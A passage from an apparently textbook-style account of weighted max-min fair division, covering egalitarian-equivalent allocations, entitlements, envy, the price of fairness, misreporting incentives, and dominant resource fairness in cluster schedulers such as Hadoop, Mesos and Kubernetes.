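The number λᵢ rises whenever player i gets a bundle they prefer, so it is a utility function, and the earlier results apply to it. If the goods are divisible, preferences are continuous and everyone wants more of every good, a solution is Pareto-optimal and gives all players the same λ. Each player is then indifferent between their own bundle and λ times the whole stock. Because this reference bundle is the same for everyone, the allocation is called egalitarian-equivalent. Conversely, any Pareto-optimal allocation with equal λs solves the max-min problem. If the λᵢ are quasiconcave, meaning that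 preferences are convex, bisection still finds the solution.

For linear utilities, λᵢ is the value of player i's bundle divided by the value of the whole stock, so the result coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Ann and Bob each find their bundle as good as 7/11, or about 64 per cent, of all the apples and all the bread. These reference bundles are used only for measurement. Ann and Bob could not both receive one, because the two together would need 127 per cent of the stock.

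We can measure along the ray of multiples of any fixed bundle of goods, not only the whole stock, and the result depends on the bundle we choose. With linear utilities, measuring along the multiples of a bundle r is equivalent to using the weights uᵢ(r), the value of r to each player i.

| Reference mixture | Matching weights (Ann, Bob) | Utilities (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| apples only | (6, 3) | (7.78, 3.89) |
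| equal parts, as in the whole stock | (10, 10) | (6.36, 6.36) |
| 7 parts apples to 12 parts bread | (6, 7) | (6, 7) |
| bread only | (4, 7) | (4.44, 7.78) |

The weights in the third row are for 7/15 of the apples and 12/15 of the bread, which Ann values at 6 and Bob at 7. So Nash's solution appears here as well.

The rays reach only part of the frontier. Ann values any common bundle between 4/7 and 2 times as much as Bob does, so the Pareto-optimal, egalitarian-equivalent allocations run from (4.44, 7.78) to (7.78, 3.89). No mixture makes the rule produce (3, 8.5) or (9, 1.75). This answers the emptiness objection even if someone chooses the ray after the fact.

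The answer is much stronger when there are many players and few goods. With m goods, only the proportions of the mixture matter, so choosing a ray means choosing m − 1 numbers. The frontier for n players usually has n − 1 dimensions. When Carol, who values apples and bread at 5 each, joins Ann and Bob, the frontier is a surface, but the only number to choose is still the share of apples in the mixture. As that share rises from 0 to 1, the weights move along a line from (4, 7, 5) for bread to (6, 3, 5) for apples, and the allocations trace a curve on the surface. With twenty players and two goods, the allocations would trace a curve in a frontier of nineteen dimensions.

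Adding more goods weakens the restriction. Suppose the stock also includes cherries that only Ann likes and walnuts that only Bob likes. Mixtures of the two then produce weights in any proportion, so every Pareto-optimal allocation of the enlarged stock is egalitarian-equivalent. The emptiness objection therefore applies again unless the ray is fixed in advance. The ray through the whole stock is the obvious choice, but the reason for choosing it has to come from outside the players' preferences.

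In *Two Criteria for Social Decisions*, Fleurbaey (2004) looks for such reasons by comparing Pazner and Schmeidler's measure with a close rival. Both rank allocations by the worst-off player. The rival, which Fleurbaey calls the Walrasian criterion, lets players trade. It measures each player by the fraction of the stock's market value they would need to buy something as good as their present bundle. The prices are those that make the smallest of these fractions as large as possible.

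| Utilities (Ann, Bob) | Smallest fraction, Pazner–Schmeidler | Smallest fraction, Walrasian |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), the equal split | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| (6.36, 6.36) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| (6, 7) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

At (6, 7), Ann holds all the apples and Bob all the bread. If both goods cost the same, each bundle is worth half of the stock. No cheaper bundle would leave either player equally well off, so both fractions are 0.5. When preferences are convex, the best allocations by the Walrasian criterion are those that people would reach by trading with equal budgets.

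Fleurbaey finds that the two criteria share most of their ethical foundations. Under both, an allocation is better if everyone prefers it, and a transfer between two people with the same preferences is an improvement if the giver has more of everything. Both also depend only on the players' indifference curves through the bundles being compared. This last condition lets them escape Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rankings of two options that use only people's preferences between those two. Finding λᵢ also requires knowing where an indifference curve crosses the ray.

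The Pazner–Schmeidler and Walrasian criteria differ in when the equal split, or something near it, should beat an allocation whose average bundle is smaller in every good. Fleurbaey's condition for the Pazner–Schmeidler criterion applies to the equal split itself, even if it is inefficient, but only against allocations in which one person has the least of every good. His condition for the Walrasian criterion applies to efficient allocations in which everyone has at least some common fraction of an equal share. So the first criterion tends to favour the equal split, and the second efficiency. Fleurbaey also shows that when preferences need not be convex, a weak condition that both criteria satisfy in the convex case singles out the Pazner–Schmeidler criterion.

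### Entitlements

The weights can come from prior entitlements, as when heirs inherit different fractions of an estate or partners have put different sums into a business. In *Cooperation in Dividing the Cake*, Dall'Aglio, Brânzei and Tijs (2008) say that the usual way to handle unequal rights to a cake is to divide each player's utility by their weight. If each player values the whole cake at 1, a player with weight wᵢ has a fair share when they value their piece at no less than wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights.

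Using entitlements as weights on utility can give players shares that differ from their entitlements. Suppose Ann is entitled to two thirds of a single good and Bob to one third, and the whole good is worth 1 to each. If both utilities are the square root of the share, weights (2, 1) give Ann four times Bob's share, or 80 per cent of the good. If both are the square of the share, she gets about 59 per cent. With linear utilities, she gets exactly two thirds.

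Pazner and Schmeidler's measure removes the distortion because λᵢ is measured in fractions of the goods themselves. Lahiri (1997), in *Share Equivalent and Equitarian Allocations for Problems of Fair Division*, combines this measure with entitlements in two ways. Each player i is entitled to a share sᵢ, which is part of the problem's description and which Lahiri regards as supplied by the planner.

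- In an **equitarian** allocation, each player is indifferent between their bundle and a common multiple k of their entitlement, so λᵢ = k × sᵢ.
- In a **naturally share equivalent** allocation, each player is indifferent between their bundle and their entitlement plus a common fraction c of the whole stock, so λᵢ = sᵢ + c.

If Ann's share is two thirds and Bob's is one third, the equitarian allocation gives them utilities (7.78, 3.89), which is the weighted max-min solution for weights (2, 1). Each is as well off as if their share had grown by a sixth. The naturally share equivalent allocation gives them (7.58, 4.24), and each is as well off as if they had received their share plus 1/11 of the stock.

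Lahiri proves that Pareto-optimal allocations of both kinds exist and that each kind solves a max-min problem for suitable utility functions. In bargaining terms, the equitarian rule starts from the origin and uses the shares as weights. The other rule starts from the point where everyone holds their entitlement, (6.67, 3.33), and divides the gains from trade equally. Both rules take Ann's two-thirds entitlement as given, and the choice between them depends on whether an entitlement is a claim to a proportion of whatever the group achieves or property that its owner holds before trading.

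### Coalitions

Even when all individuals have equal rights, weights matter if players form coalitions before the cake is cut. The obvious weight for a coalition is its size. Dall'Aglio, Brânzei and Tijs assume that the members of a coalition compensate one another with money. With these weights, the max-min rule maximizes the smallest average utility per member in any coalition. Under the usual condition for equal ratios, this average is the same in every coalition.

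Merging groups never lowers this average. Any outcome that gives each of several small groups at least a certain average also gives their union at least that average, so merging only relaxes the problem. If everyone joins one coalition and divides the proceeds equally, no subgroup can do better by breaking away.

Yet size turns out to be a poor weight for a smaller coalition. Dall'Aglio and colleagues give an example with three players and a cake in three parts, each of uniform quality:

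| Player | Left part | Middle part | Right part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without coalitions, each player gets a utility of 0.4231. Player 1 has the middle part, player 3 has the left part, and player 2 has most of the right part. Players 1 and 3 share the rest of the right part. If players 1 and 2 pool what they have, player 1 gives player 2 a small piece of the right part, which player 2 values more than player 1 does. Their joint utility rises from 0.8462 to 0.8615, and player 3 still has 0.4231.

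If players 1 and 2 merge into one player with weight 2 before the division, their joint utility is only 0.86. The allocation equalizes utility per unit of weight, so they have to share the benefits of their cooperation with player 3, who gets 0.43 without cooperating with anyone. The pair would do better to merge after the division.

To remove the incentive to wait, Dall'Aglio and colleagues replace the size of a coalition with the utility its members would reach by taking part separately and pooling their pieces afterwards. In the example, the weights are 0.8615 for the pair and 0.4231 for player 3. The pair then gets 0.8662 and player 3 gets 0.4254, so they all gain from the early merger, and the pair keeps its advantage. In general, merging early leaves no one worse off, because the allocation that the players reach by dividing first and pooling later is still available. That allocation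 gives every participant a ratio of utility to weight of at least 1, so the best allocation does too.

The new weights are harder to find because, as Dall'Aglio and Di Luca point out, computing them requires solving the equal-weight problem first. Weighting by size treats every person alike, whether or not they belong to a group. The new weights are instead based on the view that a coalition deserves the surplus its cooperation creates, measured from the equal-weight division.

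## What the rule guarantees and what it costs

Under mild conditions, players who agree on weights before they see an allocation can each count on a minimum share of the value of the goods. The rule gives them less protection against envy, loss of total utility and false reports.

### Guaranteed shares

If utilities are linear, every player values the whole stock at 1, and the weights add up to 1, then the weighted max-min rule gives each player i a utility of at least wᵢ. Giving each player i the fraction wᵢ of every good uses exactly the available stock and gives player i a utility of wᵢ, so every ratio of utility to weight is 1. The max-min solution makes the smallest ratio as large as possible, so that ratio is at least 1 and no player i gets less than wᵢ.

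With weights (2/3, 1/3), Ann is sure of two thirds of the 10 she assigns to the whole stock, or 6.67, and Bob is sure of 3.33. They get 7.78 and 3.89, more than these minimums, because the proportional split is not Pareto-optimal. If the best t were 1, the proportional split would be a solution and therefore Pareto-optimal, since every solution is Pareto-optimal when utility can always pass between players. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) proves the equal-weight version for leximin, where it holds even if some players have no use for some of the goods.

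The argument also covers concave utilities, since a fraction wᵢ of the stock is worth at least wᵢ times as much as the whole. It fails for the two people who share an hour of machine time if their utilities equal the squares of their shares. Each values the whole hour at 1 but gets only 0.25. Indivisible goods also break the guarantee, because they can't be split proportionally.

The guarantee depends on the players' values having a common total. When Ann doubled her numbers, equal weights gave her a bundle worth 4 in the old units, less than the 5 she would get from half of everything. Fair-division websites avoid this by giving each visitor the same number of points to spread over the objects. Bogomolnaia and colleagues mention Spliddit, which gives each visitor 1,000 points.

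### Envy

A player envies another when they would rather have the other's bundle than their own. With two players, equal weights, linear utilities and equal totals, neither player envies the other. Each values their own bundle at no less than half of the total, so they value the other bundle at no more than half. Dall'Aglio and Di Luca credit this result to Steven Brams and Alan Taylor.

Dall'Aglio and Hill (2003) showed in *Maximin share and minimax envy in fair-division problems* that envy can occur with three players. For example, when Carol joins Ann and Bob, equal weights give all three a utility of 3.93. Bob values Carol's bundle, 35 per cent of the apples and 44 per cent of the bread, at 4.11, so he envies her. Carol has no favourite good, so she needs a larger quantity of goods to reach the same utility.

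Minimising envy directly can produce an allocation that is not Pareto-optimal. Dall'Aglio and Hill give examples where this happens even though every piece with value for one player has value for all.

Equal budgets remove the envy because everyone can afford everyone else's bundle. If Ann, Bob and Carol have one unit of money each, each good costs 1.5 units. Ann buys two thirds of the apples, Bob buys two thirds of the bread, and Carol buys a third of each.

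| Rule | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Carol's utility | Bob's value for Carol's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min, equal weights | 3.93 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.11 |
| Equal budgets | 4 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Carol now gets exactly a third of her total and no gain from trade. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give a more extreme example of this contrast, in which nine players each want a different one of nine goods and a tenth player likes all nine equally. With equal budgets, the tenth player gets a tenth of each good and the others get nine tenths of their favourites. The max-min rule, with utilities scaled to the same total, gives the tenth player half of every good. Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider this too generous, although no player envies another in either allocation.

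Unequal weights can create envy even between two players. With weights (2, 1), Bob gets 5/9 of the bread, worth 3.89 to him, and he values Ann's bundle at 6.11. But if Ann is entitled to twice as much as Bob, he has no reason to expect a bundle as good as hers. Weighted envy-freeness allows for this by dividing the value of each bundle by its owner's weight. For Bob, this gives 3.06 for Ann's bundle and 3.89 for his own, so he has no weighted envy.

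With two players, linear utilities and equal totals, the rule never produces weighted envy. If the totals are 1 and the weights add up to 1, Bob values his own bundle at w_Bob or more, so he values Ann's at no more than w_Ann. Carol's case, which has equal weights, shows that the result does not extend to three players.

*Weighted Envy-Freeness in the Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues, 2019) shows that a player can have either weighted envy or ordinary envy without the other. If a player with weight 3 holds two of three identical items and a player with weight 1 holds the third, the first player has weighted envy, since 2/3 of an item per unit of weight is less than 1, but would not want to swap bundles. When goods are divisible, players who want to rule out weighted envy can instead use their weights as budgets in a market. With linear utilities, no bundle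 on the market then offers a player more utility per unit of money than their own.

### When there is more to divide

Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) describes a principle of solidarity, which says that when circumstances change and nobody in the group is responsible, everyone should gain or everyone should lose. For supplies, this means that nobody should lose when there are more goods. Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that if a rule violates this, someone has a reason to sabotage the discovery of new goods.

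The max-min rule passes this test if the weights and utility scales stay fixed and all players have the same ratio of utility to weight, both before and after the change. Every old allocation remains possible when supplies grow, so the best t cannot fall, and each player's utility, wᵢt, cannot fall either. With equal weights and one unit of apples, Ann and Bob each get a utility of 6.36 when there is one unit of bread, 8.91 when there are two and 11.45 when there are three.

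Rules that maximise a sum can fail the test. Suppose Ann and Bob share a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and 8 processors. Each of Ann's jobs needs 1 gigabyte and 3 processors, and each of Bob's needs 3 gigabytes and 1 processor. The largest total is four jobs, two for each. If 16 more processors arrive, the largest total is eight jobs, all of them Ann's, so Bob gets nothing. Maximising the product of the two job counts, which is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, would cut Bob from 2 jobs to 1.33. The max-min rule with equal weights leaves both with 2. With linear utilities and fixed coefficients, the weighted sum rule passes the test because each good keeps going to the same player.

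When the ratios are unequal, adding a good can leave a player worse off under the max-min rule. In the inheritance, equal weights give Ann the desk and Bob the piano, for utilities of (4, 7). Suppose a clock turns up that is worth 3 to Bob and nothing to Ann. The rule now gives Ann the piano and Bob the desk and the clock, for utilities of (6, 6). The smallest utility rises from 4 to 6, but Bob's falls from 7 to 6, so he would have done better to hide the clock.

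The share guarantee requires equal totals and this result requires fixed scales, but new goods can make the totals unequal if the scales stay fixed. With three units of bread, Bob values the whole stock at 24, so half of it is worth 12 to him. He gets 11.45, which is more than he had before but less than 12. Rescaling the utilities to equal totals restores the share guarantee, but the scales then change every time the stock changes.

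With three players, rescaling can make someone lose. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give this example:

| Player | Good A | Good B | Good C | New good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Before D arrives, each player gets their favourite good, worth 60 per cent of their total. D raises the totals of players 2 and 3 from 5 to 9, so splitting it between them would leave each with only 5/9, or 55.6 per cent. To equalise the percentages, the rule takes about 7 per cent of A from player 1 to compensate players 2 and 3, even though they have gained from D. All three end up with 55.9 per cent.

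Equal budgets avoid this problem, and for linear utilities they also prevent envy and guarantee each player at least the value of an equal share. For these reasons, Bogomolnaia and colleagues prefer them to the rescaled max-min rule for dividing goods. The case for equal budgets is weaker when players need goods in fixed proportions. Even with two players and two goods, no efficient rule can then both guarantee the equal share and ensure that no one loses when there are more goods to divide. For chores, they prefer the max-min rule, because equal budgets can lead to a huge number of different outcomes, with no continuous way of choosing among them.

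### The loss in total utility

The largest total utility Ann and Bob can reach is 13, at (6, 7). The cost of the max-min rule depends on the weights:

| Weights (Ann, Bob) | Total utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 7) | 13 | 0% |
| (1, 1) | 12.73 | 2.1% |
| (1, 2) | 12 | 7.7% |
| (2, 1) | 11.67 | 10.3% |

Such a loss is easiest to interpret when the utilities share a natural unit, such as money. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) gives the example of air traffic, where researchers have designed schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays. Authorities have mostly not adopted them, apparently because some airlines would be worse off.

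Bertsimas and his co-authors define the price of fairness as the percentage of the largest total that a fair rule gives up. They assume that the achievable set is convex and compact, and they study the leximin version with each utility divided by the player's best outcome. If all n players have the same best outcome, the loss is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

The proof uses sum coefficients α for which the max-min solution also maximizes the weighted sum. It scales them to add up to 1 and scales the utilities so that each player's best outcome is 1. Let t be the largest achievable minimum utility. No achievable vector has a weighted sum above t. Some achievable vector gives player i a utility of 1, so αᵢ is at most t.

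In the allocation with the largest total, the players' shortfalls from 1, each multiplied by that player's coefficient, add up to at least 1 − t. No coefficient is greater than t, so the shortfalls add up to at least (1 − t)/t. The largest total is therefore at most n + 1 − 1/t, while the max-min total is at least nt. The ratio of the second bound to the first is smallest at t = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

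*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the exact worst case for the rule that maximises the product of utilities, which is cheaper:

| Players | Largest loss, max-min | Largest loss, product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30% |
| 20 | 81.9% | 60% |

Losses this large can occur in ordinary problems. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a network of three links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. Three short connections use a different link each, and two long connections use all three links. The largest total is 3, with the long connections shut off. Three connections share each link, so max-min gives all five connections 1/3, for a total of 5/3. The loss is 44.4 per cent, the worst possible for five players.

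In the running example, the bound applies to weights of (1, 1) but not (2, 1). For any weights, if the players' best outcomes are all equal and the achievable set is convex, a Pareto-optimal allocation loses at most 1 − 1/n of the largest total. Its total cannot be below one player's best outcome, because some mixture of the players' favourite allocations would then be better for everyone. In the running example, the loss approaches 23 per cent as Ann's share of the weight approaches 1.

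The limit of 1 − 1/n on the loss also holds when the players' best outcomes differ, provided that each player's weight equals their best outcome. Each player then gets at least 1/n of their best outcome, so the total is at least 1/n of the sum of the best outcomes. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the loss can come arbitrarily close to this limit when one player's best outcome is far larger than all the others.

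Without convexity, max-min can lose almost all of the total utility, even with two players. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, either one player gets all the resources and a utility of 1, or both share them and get a tiny utility ε each. Max-min chooses sharing, so total utility falls from 1 to 2ε, a loss of 1 − 2ε. They suggest this could happen with wireless transmitters that interfere badly with one another.

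For indivisible goods, *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019) measures how much total value the max-min rule loses when every player's total is scaled to 1. With two players, the rule gives up at most a third of the largest total. With more players, the largest total can exceed the best max-min total by a factor proportional to the number of players, n. These figures assume that someone picks the tied solution with the largest total. If three players divide two items, one player always gets nothing, so every allocation is a max-min solution, including those that give items to players with no use for them. Leximin limits the loss to a factor of order n.

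### Players who gain little from the goods

Suppose a whole unit of a single good is worth 1 to Ann and 100 to Bob. With equal weights and no rescaling of utilities, Ann gets 100/101 of the good. Each has a utility of 0.99, and the total is 1.98 instead of a possible 100. If Bob learns to get 1,000 from the whole unit, his share falls from 1/101 to 1/1,001. The rule gives Ann nearly everything because she gets so much less utility from the good than Bob does.

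The same problem arises with donated kidneys, whose benefit doctors measure in quality-adjusted life years. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that maximising the total could disadvantage groups of patients with smaller expected gains. Equalising the gains would instead favour the patients whom a transplant helps least.

One reply is to compare players by their resources instead of their utilities. This is the approach of egalitarian-equivalent allocations, which measure each player by the fraction of the whole stock they find as good as their own bundle. This measure gives Ann and Bob half of the good each, as weights of (1, 100) do. Thomson's survey likewise concentrates on resources and opportunities and avoids comparing utilities.

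Equal resources can be unfair for other reasons. If Ann gets little from the good because she is ill, half of it may be too little for her. If the good is a medicine that barely works on her, half may be too much, since Bob gives up 50 units of utility so that she can gain 0.5. The utilities are 1 and 100 in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases by utilities alone. Philosophers and economists, including Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen, Amartya Sen and John Roemer, have long debated whether fairness concerns resources, welfare, opportunities or what people are able to do with their lives.

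Nakamura's family of weights offers a compromise. If the weights are the square roots of the players' best outcomes, (1, 10), Ann gets 10/11 of the good, and the utilities are 0.91 and 9.09. Someone still has to justify the weight of 10, however.

### False reports

The solutions so far assume that everyone reports their values truthfully. Ann and Bob can both gain by lying, even if the reports must add up to 10. The table uses equal weights and shows true utilities.

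| Ann's report (apples, bread) | Bob's report (apples, bread) | True utilities (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4), true | (3, 7), true | (6.36, 6.36) |
| (3.1, 6.9) | (3, 7), true | (7.12, 5.04) |
| (6, 4), true | (5.9, 4.1) | (5.04, 7.48) |
| (3.1, 6.9) | (5.9, 4.1) | (3.64, 3.64) |

In the second row, Ann understates the value of the apples, which she gets anyway. Her reported utility drops, so the rule gives her more bread to compensate. As her report approaches Bob's true values, she takes all the gains from trade and Bob's utility falls to 5. It can't fall further, because the share guarantee protects a truthful player whatever the others report. The guarantee doesn't cover players who lie. If both do, Ann gets most of the bread and Bob gets the apples, and each is worse off than with half of everything.

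Ann can gain something without knowing Bob's values. If she reports (5, 5), she gets 6.67. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that under the rescaled max-min rule with equal weights, a player always gains by overstating goods they don't receive and understating goods they receive in full, as long as the lie doesn't change which players receive some of each good. Such lies are hard to detect because few people can check how much a player would have enjoyed a good they never received.

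With equal budgets, small lies of this kind don't help. If Ann reported (5, 5), she would still get just the apples. Larger lies can still help. For example, reporting (3.1, 6.9) would raise her utility from 6 to 7.10. Bogomolnaia and colleagues recall a general result that, even with linear utilities, no efficient rule that treats identical players alike can ensure that truthful reporting is always the best choice. The result does not extend to players who need goods in fixed proportions. Under some versions of the max-min rule, those players can never gain by lying.

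## Uses in computing clusters and communication networks

Many players in computing clusters need goods in fixed proportions. A program might need one processor and four gigabytes of memory for each task, and extra memory is useless to it without extra processors. Under some versions of the max-min rule, such players can never gain by lying about their needs, which is one reason cluster engineers adopted it. Network engineers had already used the rule for decades to divide link capacity.

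### Dominant resource fairness

When users share only one resource, such as processors, water-filling is enough to apply the max-min rule. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends the rule to several resources. A user's dominant resource is the one for which the user's tasks need the largest fraction of the total supply, and the user's dominant share is the fraction of that resource the user receives. The extended rule gives each user resources in the proportions their tasks need and makes the smallest dominant share as large as possible.

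In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is this user's dominant resource. Each of the second user's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so the second user's dominant resource is processors. If the users run y and z tasks, and can run fractions of a task, the limits are

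y + 3z ≤ 9 for processors,

4y + z ≤ 18 for memory,

2y/9 = z/3 for equal dominant shares.

The last line gives y = 1.5z, and the processors run out at z = 2. The first user therefore runs 3 tasks and the second runs 2. Each has a dominant share of 2/3, and 4 GB of memory stays unused.

Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, simplify the calculation by dividing each user's needs by their need for the dominant resource, with all needs measured as fractions of the supply. The first user's needs become 1/2 for processors and 1 for memory, and the second user's become 1 and 1/6. If dᵢᵣ is user i's need for resource r on this scale, a user with a dominant share of u uses u × dᵢᵣ of resource r. With weights wᵢ, each user's dominant share is wᵢt, where

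t = 1 / (the maximum over r of Σᵢ wᵢdᵢᵣ).

With weights (2, 1), the sum is 2 × 1/2 + 1 = 2 for processors and 2 × 1 + 1/6 = 13/6 for memory. Memory has the larger sum, so t = 6/13 and the dominant shares are 12/13 and 6/13.

| Weights | Dominant shares | Tasks | What runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.67, 0.67 | 3, 2 | processors |
| (5, 3) | 0.91, 0.55 | 4.09, 1.64 | both |
| (2, 1) | 0.92, 0.46 | 4.15, 1.38 | memory |

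The frontier again has two segments. Processors are the limiting resource on one and memory on the other, and the segments meet where the users' dominant shares are 10/11 and 6/11.

Dominant resource fairness gives the same allocation as the egalitarian-equivalent rule. A user who receives a fraction λ of every resource runs out of their dominant resource first, so their dominant share is λ. A user's dominant share is therefore the fraction of the whole stock that they find as good as their own bundle, which is Pazner and Schmeidler's measure. Each user's highest possible dominant share is 1, so the rule also gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With entitlements of 2/3 and 1/3 as weights, the rule gives Lahiri's equitarian allocation, in which each user is as well off as with 18/13 of their entitlement.

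### Two rejected alternatives

The slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, compare DRF with a more obvious rule, which equalises the sum of each user's resource shares. Suppose a cluster has 70 processors and 70 GB of memory, the first user's tasks each need 2 processors and 2 GB, and the second's each need 1 processor and 2 GB. Equalising the sums gives the first user 15 tasks and the second 20. The first user then has 43 per cent of each resource and would do better with a private cluster half the size. DRF gives each user half of the memory, enough for 17.5 tasks.

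The other alternative is to give everyone an equal budget and let them trade. In the cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB, this gives dominant shares of 91 and 55 per cent, with nothing left over. But if the second user claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, the shares become 80 and 60 per cent, and that user runs 1.8 tasks instead of 1.64. Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie would not change the allocation, because processors still run out first.

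The slides also give real examples of users cheating. One cloud provider had separate quotas for two kinds of work, called map and reduce, and some users who found that the map quota was low disguised their map work as reduce work. A search company promised dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran empty loops.

### Why lying does not pay

Suppose every user needs some of every resource, the weights are equal, and one user lies about its needs. Let t be the common dominant share with honest reports and t′ the common share after the lie.

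If t′ is no larger than t, the liar receives at most t′ of any resource, including the true dominant one, so the liar gains nothing. If t′ is larger than t, all the other users receive more of any resource that ran out when everyone was honest. This leaves less of it for the liar, who would need more of it to run more tasks.

Parkes and colleagues extend the result to weights, to users who don't need every resource, and to groups, so that if several users lie together, at least one of them does not gain. Their rule is also Pareto-optimal and free of weighted envy, and it gives each user at least as much value as they would get from the resources they contributed.

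The weights in their version can differ by resource, and wᵢᵣ is the fraction of resource r that user i contributed to the cluster. Each user i gets a dominant share proportional to the smallest wᵢᵣ/dᵢᵣ over the resources they need, which is the dominant share they could reach using only what they contributed.

Suppose the first user contributed 6 processors and 6 GB to the cluster of the example, and the second contributed 3 processors and 12 GB. Alone, the first could run 1.5 tasks, limited by memory, and the second could run 1, limited by processors. Both would have a dominant share of 1/3, so the rule treats them equally and they run 3 and 2 tasks, twice as many as each could run alone.

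Nobody can lose by pooling, for the same reason that the max-min rule guarantees shares: everyone could still use just what they contributed.

When some users need none of a resource, the allocation requires extra rounds, as in water-filling. In an example from *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, the first of three users needs only resource 1, and the other two need only resource 2. The first round gives everyone a dominant share of 1/2 and uses up resource 2. The second round gives the first user the rest of resource 1. If the first user's tasks also needed a tiny amount of resource 2, there would be no second round, and the first user would get about half of resource 1 instead of all of it.

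Extra rounds also weaken the protection against collusion. A user can sometimes help another, without losing anything, by exaggerating a need so that a third user's allocation stops growing early. Parkes and colleagues give a five-user example in which this raises the helped user's dominant share from 1/2 to 2/3.

### The cost with several resources

If each user's utility is their dominant share, total utility with m resources is at most m, because the dominant shares of users with the same dominant resource sum to at most 1. Under dominant resource fairness with equal weights, each of the n users gets a dominant share of at least 1/n, so total utility is at least 1. The rule therefore achieves at least 1/m of the maximum total utility.

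Parkes and colleagues show that the total can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose there are three resources, three specialists who each need a different one, and 97 users who need all three equally. Giving each specialist all of their resource yields a total of 3. Dominant resource fairness gives everyone 1/98 of each resource they need, for a total of about 1.02.

Parkes and colleagues prove that any rule has the same worst case if it guarantees everyone the value of an equal split, rules out envy, or makes honest reporting each user's best strategy. The loss is small in the two-user example, where the largest total is 16/11 and equal weights give 4/3, about 8 per cent less.

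### Whole tasks

A task that needs 2 processors usually can't run at half speed on 1. When tasks can't be split, dominant resource fairness still discourages lying and protects equal shares, but it can waste resources. Parkes and colleagues describe two users who share one resource, where each of the first user's tasks needs 1/10 of it and each of the second's needs 2/5. If each user gets half, the first can run 5 tasks and the second can run 1. With shares of 3/5 and 2/5, the first could run 6 and the second could still run 1.

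No rule can be efficient, protect equal shares and discourage lying at once. Suppose two users each have tasks that need slightly more than half of a resource. An efficient rule runs one task, and the other user gets nothing. If the loser claims that half is enough for a task, a rule that protects equal shares must give them at least half. What remains is too little for the winner, so an efficient rule gives the loser everything. The loser can then run a task, and so gains by lying.

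Parkes and colleagues stop guaranteeing honesty and keep the other two properties. Their procedure hands out one task at a time, each time choosing the user whose extra task keeps the largest dominant share in the cluster as small as possible. It also limits envy: nobody would prefer another user's bundle to their own once one task's worth of resources was removed from it. They report that the more intuitive procedure, which maximises the smallest dominant share at each step, does not have all these properties.

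Actual schedulers nevertheless use something close to the intuitive version. Whenever resources are free, they start a task for the user with the smallest dominant share divided by weight. In the two-user cluster with weights (2, 1), both users' ratios are 1/3 once the first user has 3 tasks and the second has 1, so the tie-break decides the outcome. The final allocation is 4 tasks for the first user and 1 for the second if the first user goes next, and otherwise 3 and 2, the same as with equal weights.

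### From Hadoop and Mesos to Kubernetes

In 2011, cluster schedulers usually divided each machine into a fixed number of slots and shared the slots equally. Each slot holds one task, whatever the task needs. Too many slots per machine make tasks compete for memory and slow each other down, while too few leave processors idle. Ghodsi and colleagues ran dominant resource fairness in the cluster manager Mesos and compared it with slots. In their simulation of a week of work at Facebook, completion times were shorter than with slots.

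Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large data sets, offers the rule as an option. According to Apache Hadoop's *Fair Scheduler*, fairness depends on memory alone by default, but administrators can switch to dominant shares of memory and processors. Hadoop requires a calculator of dominant resources to schedule GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and Cloudera's *YARN Resource Management* describes this calculator as based on the same model. Administrators set the weights in a configuration file. A sample file in Cloudera's *Configuring the Fair Scheduler* gives one queue a weight of 4 and the development queue a weight of 1.

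Apache Mesos used the weighted rule, which worked poorly when GPUs were scarce. Its *Improve DRF behavior with scarce resources* describes a cluster of 1,001 machines, only one of which has a GPU. A group of users that takes this GPU has a dominant share of 100 per cent, so the scheduler offers it nothing else, even if it holds only 0.1 per cent of the processors. The rule assumes that each user has one kind of task with fixed proportions, but this group also has tasks that need no GPU. Version 1.0.0 added an option to exclude chosen resources from fair sharing. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Mesos* records that the project retired in August 2025.

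Much of this work has moved to Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters, and to add-ons that queue large jobs. One add-on, Volcano, starts the job with the smallest dominant share first, according to its *DRF* documentation. In the example given there, the cluster has 100 processors and 400 GB of memory. A task that needs 2 processors and 8 GB takes 2 per cent of each, and a task that needs 1 processor and 32 GB takes 8 per cent of the memory, so the first task starts first. In the sample configuration, job priority ranks above dominant shares, so dominant shares only decide the order of jobs with equal priority. Huawei Cloud's *DRF Scheduling* describes the same method as a cluster setting.

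### Sharing GPUs above a quota

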